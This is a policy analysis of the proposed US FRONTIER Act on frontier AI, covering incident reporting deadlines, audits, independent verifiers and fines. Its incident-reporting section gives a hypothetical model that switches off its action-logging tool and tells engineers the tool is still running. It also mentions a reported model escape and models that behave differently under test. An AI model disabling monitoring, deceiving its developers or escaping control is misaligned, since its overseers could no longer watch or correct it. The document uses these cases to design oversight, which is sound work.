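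*Congress moves at tech pace* points out that only one of the four, a catastrophe that has already happened, requires any harm. It interprets "loss of control" to include any escape from a test environment and asks Congress to write that interpretation into the bill. The bill doesn't currently define the term, so a developer could argue that it never lost control of an escaped model because it could still shut the model down.

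| Event or deadline | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| Unauthorized access to weights, without copying or changes | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Loss of control, nobody hurt | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Deception that raises catastrophic risk | Only if it fits another category | Reportable | Reportable |
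| Failure of a safeguard | Reportable | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |

The 24-hour reports go to a law enforcement agency. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule applies "except as provided in" the paragraph on these urgent reports, so a lawyer could argue that a developer who has reported to law enforcement does not also have to report to the Under Secretary. Congress should make clear that the developer must file both reports.

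The events of July show why the shorter deadline matters. The public first learned of the OpenAI model's escape when Hugging Face, whose systems the model had reached, disclosed it. OpenAI gave its own account five days later. A 15-day deadline would have allowed that delay. Under the 72-hour rule, the government might have heard from OpenAI sooner, depending on when the company had enough facts to believe that an incident had occurred.

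Under the bill, the initial incident report must include only the date, an explanation of why the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary may require more by regulation. A developer may not fully understand an incident after three days, but it can amend the report later.

The government would have to limit access to incident reports to staff who need them. From January 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly summary that doesn't name companies. The bill exempts IVO assessments, but not incident reports, from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Anthropic would explicitly exempt incident reports. That could encourage companies to be candid, but it would leave journalists and researchers with little besides the yearly summary.

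### A model that deceives its developer

Suppose a large lab uses a new model to maintain its internal software. The model switches off a tool that logs its actions and tells the engineers that the tool is still running. An engineer discovers this nine days later. Nobody is hurt, and no data leaves the company.

The June draft handles this case most simply. It has no category for deception, but the monitoring tool that failed is plausibly a "risk-mitigation measure". The lab would have 15 days from the discovery to report the failure and would not have to decide how dangerous the model was.

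Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab would have to report within 72 hours if the deception showed materially increased catastrophic risk. That is likely if the model is skilled at hacking, but much less clear if its abilities are modest. The lab would be the first to judge whether the deception meets this threshold, and it has an obvious interest in the answer. It might also have to report the deception as a loss of control, depending on how officials and courts read the term.

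Anthropic's framework has the same test for deception, with a 15-day deadline. The lab would not have to report the episode as a loss of control, because the framework counts that only when it causes death or bodily injury. The lab would still have to assess the danger of losing control of its models in its next risk report. If the episode affected that assessment, the public might learn of it within about six months. Under the FRONTIER Act, the episode might appear only as part of an anonymous yearly total.

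Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous capabilities as well as safety incidents and security breaches, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. If a model deceived someone, its developer might have to report what the model could do even if the deception did not qualify as a safety incident.

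The sponsors had reason to replace the June wording, "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". Read literally, it includes every time a user tricks a chatbot into answering a forbidden question, which could happen thousands of times a day with a popular model. But the new wording may exclude the early warnings that officials most need. A better rule would keep the 72-hour deadline for deception that raises catastrophic risk and require a monthly list of other cases where a model disabled or evaded monitoring outside a test.

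### Near misses and unnoticed incidents

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as an attempted theft of model weights that the security team stops. The FRONTIER Act does not require developers to report such an attempt if the thief never gained access to the weights. However, its wording covers a model "using deceptive techniques" to subvert controls, whether or not the model succeeds.

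Aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that aviation workers who promptly and voluntarily report them almost always avoid discipline, so they have little reason to hide near misses. The FRONTIER Act's confidential channel has no comparable protection, so a lab that voluntarily reports a near miss could give the government evidence that the lab broke its own framework.

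Attacks on a lab's infrastructure can also fall outside the definition. An intruder might steal training code or tamper with a monitoring system without touching the weights. Anthropic's framework would partly address this through its security rules. Developers would tell the government what kinds of weakness their security tests find and whether they have fixed them. They would also have channels for reporting attempts to copy a model by collecting its outputs.

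The FRONTIER Act's deadline runs from when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. A company therefore can't delay reporting by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion from its logs, but it can by not reading them. If Congress also made developers responsible for incidents they should have known about, weak monitoring would no longer be an advantage. That rule would need to define reasonable monitoring so that developers knew how much was required.

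### Whether a published framework makes a model safe

Critics object that a company can publish a framework and still release a dangerous model, and the bill's wording supports them. The developer chooses its own risk thresholds and must explain how it reviews test results before deciding on release, but the list of required contents does not prohibit releasing a model that crosses a threshold.

The duty to comply with the framework makes a company's promises enforceable, through a yearly audit and possible fines. But it also gives companies a reason to promise little, since a vague commitment is easier to keep. A company that finds a commitment inconvenient can weaken it and publish a justification within 30 days.

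The FRONTIER Act also directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and to review them every year, but the extent of this power is uncertain. The June draft expressly allowed, but did not require, rules on "thresholds, methodologies, and other considerations" for managing catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act requires rules but omits that phrase. A developer could therefore argue in court that the government may require a framework to contain thresholds but may not set them.

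An independent verification organization (IVO) would judge whether the very largest companies' safeguards were adequate. Developers in the large tier would not face this check, so the objection applies most strongly to them.

ARI and its allies want the government to set binding safety standards. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal agencies define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards each level requires, and publish them within six months. The proposal is modeled on the Energy Department's nuclear hazard categories and on the biosafety levels for laboratories.

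Binding standards would answer the objection, but they depend even more on the evaluation methods that Khan finds missing. A poor test misleads readers of a transparency report, and in a binding standard it can also lead to a dangerous model being approved or a safe one being blocked. Congress could take a smaller step now by letting companies set their own thresholds but requiring each framework to name the safeguards that must be in place before the developer releases a model that crosses one.

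### Fraud, harm to children and other smaller harms

A second objection is that rules about catastrophe miss most of the harm AI does. Suppose a model runs a scam without human oversight and takes $6,000 from each of 200,000 people. The loss is $1.2 billion, but a court would probably treat it as many incidents, so the FRONTIER Act's definition would not cover it. The June definition might have covered it, because it included theft by deception and did not require the harm to come from a single incident. If criminals directed the scam, neither definition would cover it. A chatbot that harmed 60 children in 60 separate conversations would also fall outside the FRONTIER Act.

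The sponsors can reply that other laws deal with these harms. The June draft also contained provisions on fraud. According to Lori Trahan's office, they would have raised the maximum fines for several financial crimes from $1 million to $2 million, increased penalties when criminals use AI, and added penalties for using AI to impersonate government officials. When the FRONTIER Act became a separate bill, it did not include these provisions.

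Some state laws would also continue to apply. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* notes that the June draft left state rules on deepfakes and chatbot disclosure in place. The FRONTIER Act overrides state law only on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and it exempts general laws and laws that protect minors.

One practical reason for this division is that a safety framework that addresses biological weapons risks needs different experts and tests from a policy on teenagers' use of chatbots. A bill covering everything would also be harder to pass. ARI's letter makes a similar distinction, listing binding standards for advanced AI as a minimum and child safety for chatbots among other measures that deserve attention.

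Laws against fraud or injury usually take effect after someone has noticed the harm and traced it to its source. They give the government no way to see small harms adding up across millions of users. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for reporting systems like those in health care and transportation, because many risks depend on context and may appear only after release. The Federation of American Scientists wants a federal hub to make reporting of AI incidents and risks as comprehensive as possible.

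Congress could add a system for reporting fraud, self-harm and similar problems without changing the definition of catastrophic risk. Large developers could send the government a quarterly count of serious complaints about these problems, with no 72-hour deadline. Members of the public could report the problems through the FRONTIER Act's confidential channel, which as currently proposed would accept only reports of critical safety incidents.

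## Independent auditors and evaluators

The FRONTIER Act provides for yearly outside compliance audits of the larger AI companies and, for the very largest, continuing assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO).

Suppose a framework requires a company to ask every new model 50 questions about pathogens and to delay release if the model answers more than 40 correctly. The compliance auditor would check that staff gave the test and followed the release rule. The IVO would assess whether the 50 questions reveal much about the model's ability to help a bioterrorist, and whether 40 is a sensible limit.

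For the largest developers the two checks overlap somewhat, because an IVO must also determine whether the company conforms to its framework.

### The compliance audit

Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, compliance auditors would need "demonstrated competence" but not a license. That competence would have to include experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings.

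The auditor has access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the developer may restrict note-taking and require that sensitive documents be read on its premises. The auditor's report must cover whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework, any material deviations, and the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

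An audit that checks whether a company follows its own framework is only as demanding as that framework. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with California's law by publishing a document that describes its practices in cursory and general terms. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance with such a framework.

Bullock's criticism of the Illinois audit law also applies to the FRONTIER Act. The Illinois law requires audits to follow generally accepted standards and auditors to have demonstrated competence. Bullock considers these requirements too vague to guarantee a working system, and the FRONTIER Act uses almost the same words. The Act orders the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write detailed rules for IVOs, but for compliance audits it only permits rules on how companies prepare and submit reports. Congress could extend the IVO rules on conflicts of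 interest to compliance auditors without requiring them to be licensed.

### From license to revocation

An organization that wants to become an IVO would submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would describe the organization's tests and methods, how it will keep them current, how it will prescribe corrections and check that the developer makes them, and who will do the work. An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment but would remain responsible for all of it.

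Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary must also find that every element of the plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models the IVO assesses meet the legal standard for risk. No applicant could meet this second requirement if it were read literally, because an IVO can recommend corrections but cannot make them.

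Each very large developer would choose a licensed IVO and give it timely access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could set security and confidentiality rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If these rules materially limited the IVO's work, the IVO would have to describe the limits in its report.

The IVO reports at least every six months. It sends the report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company cannot hold back an unwelcome one. A short exchange follows:

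- The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will respond to the recommended corrections.
- The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The developer must answer the recommendations, but these provisions do not expressly oblige it to carry them out.

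If an IVO learns that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, it must file a supplemental report within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to see whether someone else can reproduce a finding. If the IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can consider an emergency order.

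The Under Secretary must revoke the license of an IVO that loses its independence, seriously departs from its plan or relies on obsolete methods. An IVO also loses its license if a model it verified falls short of the legal standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This defense gives an IVO a reason to be strict, but also to list every conceivable weakness, which could make the serious ones harder to notice.

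Even if the Under Secretary licensed an IVO on the day the licensing rules came out, the first IVO report might not appear until two years after enactment. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the rules, developers have a year from the first license to hire an IVO, and the IVO then has up to six months to report. The bill sets no deadline for the first license, so the wait could be longer. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, predicts that the market will take years to set up and objects that the bill would override state laws immediately.

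### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

An IVO judges whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of both. The simplest way to apply the definition is to compare expected values. If *B* is the expected benefit, *L* is the loss from a catastrophe and *p* is its probability, the model passes when *B* exceeds *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* being below *B*/*L*.

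A hypothetical model would bring benefits worth $13 billion over the next year, and the only catastrophe considered is a pandemic, started with its help, that kills one million people. At $13 million per life, close to the value US agencies use in cost-benefit analysis, the loss would be $13 trillion. The model therefore passes if the chance of such a pandemic during the year is below 1 in 1,000.

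Two IVOs assess this model and make slightly different assumptions:

| Hypothetical estimate | First IVO | Second IVO |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts to misuse the model per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards | 10% | 15% |
| Chance that the model's help then leads to a working weapon | 5% | 7.5% |
| Chance that the weapon causes a pandemic of this size | 3% | 4.5% |
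| Expected pandemics per year | 0.0003 | 0.0015 |
| Expected loss per year | $3.9 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Verdict | Acceptable | Not acceptable |

The second IVO's estimates are each only 50% higher than the first's, but multiplying four of them together makes the expected loss five times as large and reverses the verdict. An IVO can use tests to improve its estimate for the safeguards and to learn something about how useful the model's help would be, but not to find out how many people will try to start a pandemic.

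Experience would not settle the matter either. A record of *n* years without a catastrophe would show with 95 percent confidence only that the yearly probability of one is below about 3/*n*. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe, under unchanged conditions.

The verdict also depends on which benefits count. If customers could switch to a rival's model that is almost as good, this model might add only $1 billion of benefit. The limit would then be 1 in 13,000, and even the first IVO's estimate would exceed it. The bill does not specify which benefits to count, but the Under Secretary could do so in the minimum requirements for assessments, which would at least make the IVOs' verdicts comparable.

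The standard also fails to require cheap improvements. Suppose a $10 million filter would halve the first IVO's estimate of the risk. The filter would prevent an expected loss of almost $2 billion a year, but the model already passes without it. Congress could require developers to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. As written, the standard allows a model that is twice as useful to be twice as dangerous, although many of the people at risk may never use it.

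Some weighing of this kind is unavoidable, since a rule that allowed no risk would ban every frontier model. The definition also leaves room for caution, because mitigation must be adequate "to ensure" that the benefits outweigh the risk. An IVO could therefore reasonably require a model to pass under pessimistic assumptions as well as likely ones. Under that standard, the first IVO would have to reject the model, because modest errors in its estimates would reverse the result.

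Courts have applied similar tests strictly. The D.C. Circuit (2024) ruled against four of five federal pipeline-safety standards because the agency had not adequately explained why their benefits outweighed their costs, as the law required. Although an IVO's opinion is not a federal regulation, an IVO that lost its license because a model failed the standard could challenge the Under Secretary's reasoning in court. The government would have far less accident data than it has for pipelines.

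ARI objects instead that the bill leaves the cost-benefit analysis to companies when they decide whether to release a dangerous model. Even a very large developer, which would get a second opinion from an IVO, could release a model before receiving that opinion.

### Regulatory markets

The idea behind IVOs comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, who proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in April 2023. As King describes their proposal, government would set objectives and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways to meet those objectives.

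*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed voluntary private certification that would protect developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned Ball's idea into model legislation. A similar California bill, SB 813, failed this session, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five independent verification organizations, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them.

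The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to undergo verification by an IVO and limits the IVO's liability. After a catastrophe, nobody can sue the IVO that assessed the model unless the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and the plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence.

Supporters argue that private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than a statute or an agency. King praises the bill for not writing technical standards into law, because today's criteria may soon be wrong. King also expects IVOs to attract former AI company engineers, insurance veterans and experts from government AI institutes. Lori Trahan's office called IVOs "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" when it presented the June draft.

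An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) compares IVOs to the outside checks on aircraft, drugs and company accounts. The comparison supports outside checks in general more than it supports this design, because government agencies approve aircraft and drugs. Financial auditors are the closest parallel, since companies hire and pay their own. Congress created a public board to oversee those auditors in 2002, after a series of accounting scandals.

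### Auditors who depend on their clients

The Institute for Law & AI considers the developer's power to select and pay its IVO a key design flaw, because it gives the IVO a financial reason to be lenient. Bullock makes the same point about Illinois, where auditors would compete to cause their customers the least trouble.

King replies that IVOs would compete on their records and could lose their licenses for biased or shoddy work. Revocation is a real threat, but competition may not reward strictness. King writes that no developer wants an IVO that charges more or is known for being slow or incompetent. A developer may also want one that finds few problems. Very few companies are large enough to need an IVO, so losing a single client could ruin an IVO.

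In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*, Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, promises verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". The immunity provision removes much of that accountability, so an IVO mainly risks losing its license. But no small firm could pay for even a minor share of a catastrophe, and few would accept the work without protection.

Evidence from another industry supports the objection. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully,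 and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

Leniency would be harder to detect in AI audits than in pollution audits, because a second inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but nobody can directly measure the true probability of a catastrophe.

### Ways to make auditors more independent

The July bill relies mainly on rules about conflicts of interest. IVOs would disclose their funding, check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry, and certify in each report that they have no conflicts. These rules can exclude an evaluator who owns shares in a lab, as many of the former lab engineers King hopes to attract may. The client could still hire a different IVO the next year.

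The bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and their independence. The first report is due within a year of enactment, probably before any IVO has completed an assessment. Later reports could reveal a pattern of lenient assessments, but Congress would have to pass another law to change the system.

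Anthropic's framework addresses the choice of evaluator more directly. It warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning. Government could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly in high-stakes cases, and a common industry fund could pay them. These measures are optional, which is a weakness. The framework firmly requires only that each developer regularly engage at least one qualified evaluator with no financial interest in that developer.

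Under Anthropic's proposal, evaluators would write and publish their own reviews, and could criticize the developer's conduct as long as they disclosed no confidential information. The published reviews would give a rating agency something to judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the developer publishes the IVO's report and makes the redactions.

Trahan's revised provisions of November would have the government assign IVOs to developers and would guarantee the IVOs' access. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient IVO with more work, even if they still paid for its services. Assignment is the strongest of these remedies against pressure from companies, but it would make pressure from politicians possible, because an administration could assign a harsh IVO to a company it disliked and a lenient one to a company it favored.

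That danger is plausible. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center, an independent division of the department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Choosing at random from all qualified IVOs would protect against both kinds of pressure if there were enough of them. With only two or three, a developer could soon learn what each one overlooks.

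The Institute for Law & AI would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a developer's safety. This gives insurers a strong reason to be accurate about disasters they can afford to cover, but a weaker one for the largest disasters. An insurer that sold $10 billion of coverage would bear less than 0.1 percent of the loss in the pandemic example, so it would have little financial reason to care about the rest.

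The best combination would be random assignment, payment from a common fund and occasional repeat assessments by a second IVO. The July bill already provides for the repeat assessments by letting the Under Secretary order extra ones.

### What auditors can detect

An independent auditor may still miss a serious danger. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four levels of assurance according to how much an auditor takes on trust. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* summarizes the time and access that each requires:

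| Level | Time | Access | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | Limited non-public information | Best current practice |
| 2 | Months | More internal information, including staff interviews | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Years | Nearly all internal information | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Continuing over years | All internal information | Not yet feasible |

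The FRONTIER Act would give an IVO the legal right to much of the access that the upper levels need, but the IVO would also need methods for checking the records it sees. An IVO could probably reach the second level in its first few years. An auditor can rule out significant deception by the developer only at the fourth level, so a favorable report would still depend partly on the developer's honesty. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, which makes their admission about the top two levels more credible.

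An IVO can be more confident when it tests the model itself and finds a danger than when it finds none. A model that completes a dangerous task has the skill, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, more computing power or some fine-tuning. Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it. The legal standard requires the IVO to make a judgment whether or not it finds a danger.

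Good results on a model test would not be enough. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk also comes from a company's hardware and its management, and that a model can cause harm even if it is used only inside the company. They warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers change the model or the software around it. The bill's supplemental reports partly address this, but an IVO can file one only if it notices the change. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous automated monitoring of the parts that change fastest, and deeper periodic reviews of those that change more slowly, such as management and safety culture.

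### The shortage of auditors

Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist", but it would require outside evaluation within six months of enactment. In the commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Khan points to missing evaluation methods. The lack of these methods would also delay audits.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO requirement begins only after the first IVO is licensed, which avoids an impossible deadline at the start. But the year to comply begins for every very large developer as soon as one licensed IVO has room for a client. If that IVO can take only one client and no others are licensed within the year, the remaining developers would be unable to comply. Congress could start each developer's year only when an IVO is available to assess it.

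A government that uses private verifiers still needs its own experts. To license an IVO, officials must decide whether its tests are good enough to detect a catastrophic risk, which takes much the same knowledge as running them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that the $15 million budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, is too small to assess models systematically, and that an IVO-based system would also need a properly funded CAISI. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and put it in charge of licensing. The FRONTIER Act moved licensing to the new Under Secretary, but King still wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply shared testing methods.

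Government could also do some of the auditing itself. Stein (2024) examined nine auditing regimes in other industries and found that the best division of work between public and private auditors depends heavily on conditions in each industry. Anthropic suggests that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or replace private evaluators. For the next few years, the IVOs, the compliance auditors and the government office that oversees them would all have to hire from the same small group of specialists, and compete with the AI companies for them.

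## Fines, lawsuits and the agency in charge

Under the FRONTIER Act, only a court could fine a developer for a violation, after the US Attorney General or a state attorney general had sued the developer. An auditor who found the violation could not impose a fine, and neither could the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would administer most of the act.

### From a breach to a penalty

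The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives sets a maximum civil penalty of $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. Suppose a large lab learns on 1 March that an intruder has copied the weights of one of its frontier models. It must report the theft within 72 hours but tells nobody until 20 April. The report is 47 days late, so the lab could owe up to $47 million.

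The Attorney General would file a civil suit, and the judge would set a fine up to the maximum. The bill gives no criteria for setting the fine, such as the harm done, the company's size or whether the violation was deliberate. The judge could also issue an injunction ordering the company to comply with the law. An injunction would achieve little once a late report has arrived, but it could make a developer publish a missing framework, admit an auditor or run tests it committed to in its framework. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court and risks further fines.

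The lab in this example eventually reported itself, but in many cases someone else would have to notice the breach. One source of evidence is the yearly compliance audit, which lists material departures from the developer's safety framework. The developer sends the Attorney General a redacted copy, while the Under Secretary also receives the full text, so the two offices would have to work closely together.

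An IVO may refer violations to the Attorney General and to participating states, but only violations of the bill's section on verification, such as a developer's refusal to hand over records. An IVO that discovers an unreported theft could describe it in its report to the Under Secretary, but has no express power to refer it for prosecution.

The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to inspect a lab or subpoena its documents. The Under Secretary can order extra IVO assessments, but only for the very large tier. Anthropic's plan would let the agency itself seek penalties for missing evaluations, frameworks and incident reports.

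### Breaches without a fine

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might escape a fine for a substandard safety framework. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), a framework must conform to minimum requirements that the Under Secretary will set. But the fine applies to violations of the bill's transparency section, which does not mention those requirements. A developer could therefore argue that it had broken a regulation but not the section that carries the fine. Adding one sentence to extend the penalty to breaches of the regulations would remove the ambiguity.

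The list of offenses for very large developers also seems to contain a lettering mistake. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, even though that subsection imposes no duty on developers, and omits the next one, which requires developers to keep assessment records for five years. The penalties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) did cover those records.

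A more serious gap is that a very large developer must answer its IVO's safety recommendations but need not carry them out. If the IVO recommends a better filter for questions about pathogens and the developer honestly replies that it will make only a small change, the IVO can call the response inadequate, but the developer faces no fine. The government could force the change through an emergency order only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

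Trahan's revised November provisions include corrective orders, which could require a developer to fix a weakness before it became an emergency. Such orders would also make cases easier to prove, because a court would only have to decide whether the developer had done what the order required, not whether a filter was good enough. The orders would be difficult to write, since a vague one is hard to enforce and a very detailed one may require a method that is soon out of date.

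### State attorneys general

A state attorney general who opts in to receive reports under the FRONTIER Act also gains the right to sue for the same fines and injunctions. The state must normally notify the federal government before filing, and the US Attorney General may join the case and appeal the result. If the federal government sues over the same violations, the state's existing case pauses. It resumes if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits.

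State enforcement matters most when the federal government is reluctant to act. The president appoints and can dismiss the US Attorney General, while voters elect most state attorneys general. But the pause limits this protection, because a federal official who wanted to help a company could sue it, settle for a small sum and leave the states with little to pursue. The bill is unclear about what a state could still claim after such a settlement.

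A state's right to opt in also depends on the Under Secretary. States would opt in "pursuant to" federal regulations, but the bill permits the Under Secretary to write those regulations without requiring it or setting a deadline. Until they exist, a developer could argue that no state has validly opted in and that no state may sue. The rules on safety frameworks have a 180-day deadline, and the same deadline would work for the opt-in regulations.

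### Fines and revenue

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. The maximum fine for a single breach lasting a year would be $365 million, or about two days' revenue at that rate.

The bill's smallest fine is $10,000 a day, for a large developer that operates a frontier model without filing its ownership statement or paying its registration fee. *Congress moves at tech pace* welcomes the list these filings would create as the first federal registry of frontier developers. But Anthropic earns $10,000 in about five seconds, so the fine gives a rich developer almost no reason to register, and an injunction would be more effective.

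The federal fines are still heavier than California's for a continuing breach. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53, Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures*. FPF lists the daily penalty among the June draft's changes to the state models.

The table compares the maximum daily fine with fines set as a share of revenue. The leading lab's revenue is $68 billion a year, which is Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. The small lab is hypothetical.

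| Maximum fine | Leading lab, $68 billion a year | Small lab, $100 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day for 30 days | $30 million (0.04% of revenue) | $30 million (30%) |
| $1 million a day for a year | $365 million (0.5%) | $365 million (365%) |
| 1% of yearly revenue | $680 million | $1 million |
| 3% of yearly revenue | $2.04 billion | $3 million |

A fixed daily fine could bankrupt the small lab, although a judge could choose a lower amount. The same fine would barely affect the leading lab. A single breach would have to last more than five and a half years before the fines matched 3 percent of the leading lab's yearly revenue, the percentage the European Union uses for general-purpose models.

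Whether a fine deters a company also depends on how likely the company is to have to pay it. A company that cared only about money would obey a rule if *p* × *F* were greater than *G*, where *p* is the probability that it has to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is the profit from breaking the rule.

Suppose the leading lab's framework promises 30 days of safety tests before each release. The lab skips them, releases a new model at once and runs the tests afterward. The early release brings in an extra $10 million of profit a day, or $300 million in total. If the lab has a 50 percent chance of having to pay, the results are:

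| Fine | Maximum amount | Expected cost to the lab | Greater than the $300 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | $30 million | $15 million | No |
| 1% of yearly revenue | $680 million | $340 million | Yes, narrowly |
| 3% of yearly revenue | $2.04 billion | $1.02 billion | Yes |

The daily fine would not deter the lab even if the lab were certain to pay it. That could change if the judge counted each skipped test as a separate violation. With 20 skipped tests, the maximum fine would be $600 million and the expected cost would equal the gain. The bill does not define what counts as one violation, so neither side could predict the total.

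A percentage fine is not enough by itself to deter broken promises either. If the judge imposed only a tenth of the 3 percent maximum, the expected cost would fall to $102 million and breaking the promise would be profitable again.

A fine of $1 million a day is probably plenty for routine paperwork, because writing a report costs far less and a lab gains little by filing late. The fine is too small when a breach lets a company release a valuable model sooner or hide a theft while it raises money. A suit could also take months, too long for an injunction to stop a 30-day breach. Even so, a company that skipped its tests would risk losing customers and staff, which may worry it more than the fine.

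Anthropic's framework comes closer to solving the problem by proposing penalties that rise with repeated violations and scale with global annual revenue, though it gives no percentages. As one of the highest earners, Anthropic would face some of the largest fines under the plan.

If fines scale only with revenue, a lab with no revenue would owe nothing. Congress could set the maximum fine at a daily amount or a share of revenue, whichever is higher, and use AI spending instead of revenue for labs that have no sales yet. Sara Jacobs's office announced in November that the SAFE AI Act would include civil penalties but gave no amounts.

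### A duty of care

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a broader obligation. According to Stan's summary of a Reuters report in September, AI developers would owe a duty of care and have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The rule would cover the most capable models, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies that have them.

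A developer can meet a duty to report and still breach a duty of care, because the first covers only what it tells others and the second covers how it behaves. If a lab finds that its model can help an amateur make a nerve agent, publishes an accurate report and releases the model without a safeguard, it has met its duty to report but has probably breached a duty of care. A lab with excellent safeguards that files its report a week late has breached its duty to report but has probably met a duty of care.

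In ordinary negligence law, courts often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Such a rule would require cheap safeguards that the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks does not require. Courts could also apply it to new dangers without a new statute. However, a developer might not learn what "reasonable" care meant until a court decided a case, possibly after a disaster.

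The negotiators had published no text when Stan wrote, which leaves some basic matters open:

- whether victims could sue or only the government
- whether a developer could breach the duty before anyone was hurt
- what a court could order, and how large any fine would be
- whether following a published framework would be a defense
- which dangers count, since Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats and did not mention cyberattacks

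A company could satisfy a duty to design "with the goal" of preventing catastrophe by showing that it tried, even if its precautions were poor. A duty to take reasonable care would let a court examine whether those precautions were good enough. The negotiators also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models.

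Private lawsuits could support either kind of duty. As Khan describes OpenAI's plan, companies could be liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that follow the rules. Khan calls this liability the plan's backstop and the hardest part to define. Anthropic's framework also rejects immunity, or even a presumption against liability, for developers that comply with federal rules. The FRONTIER Act gives victims no new right to sue developers, but it leaves generally applicable state laws in place, so victims could still sue for negligence.

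Liability gives a company a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. Like insurance, it works less well for the worst disasters, because no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

### Whistleblowers

Employees can discover breaches that auditors miss, which can make a fine more likely. The likelihood of a fine affects deterrence as much as its size does. Raising the chance from 10 percent to 50 percent increases the expected fine as much as multiplying its size by five.

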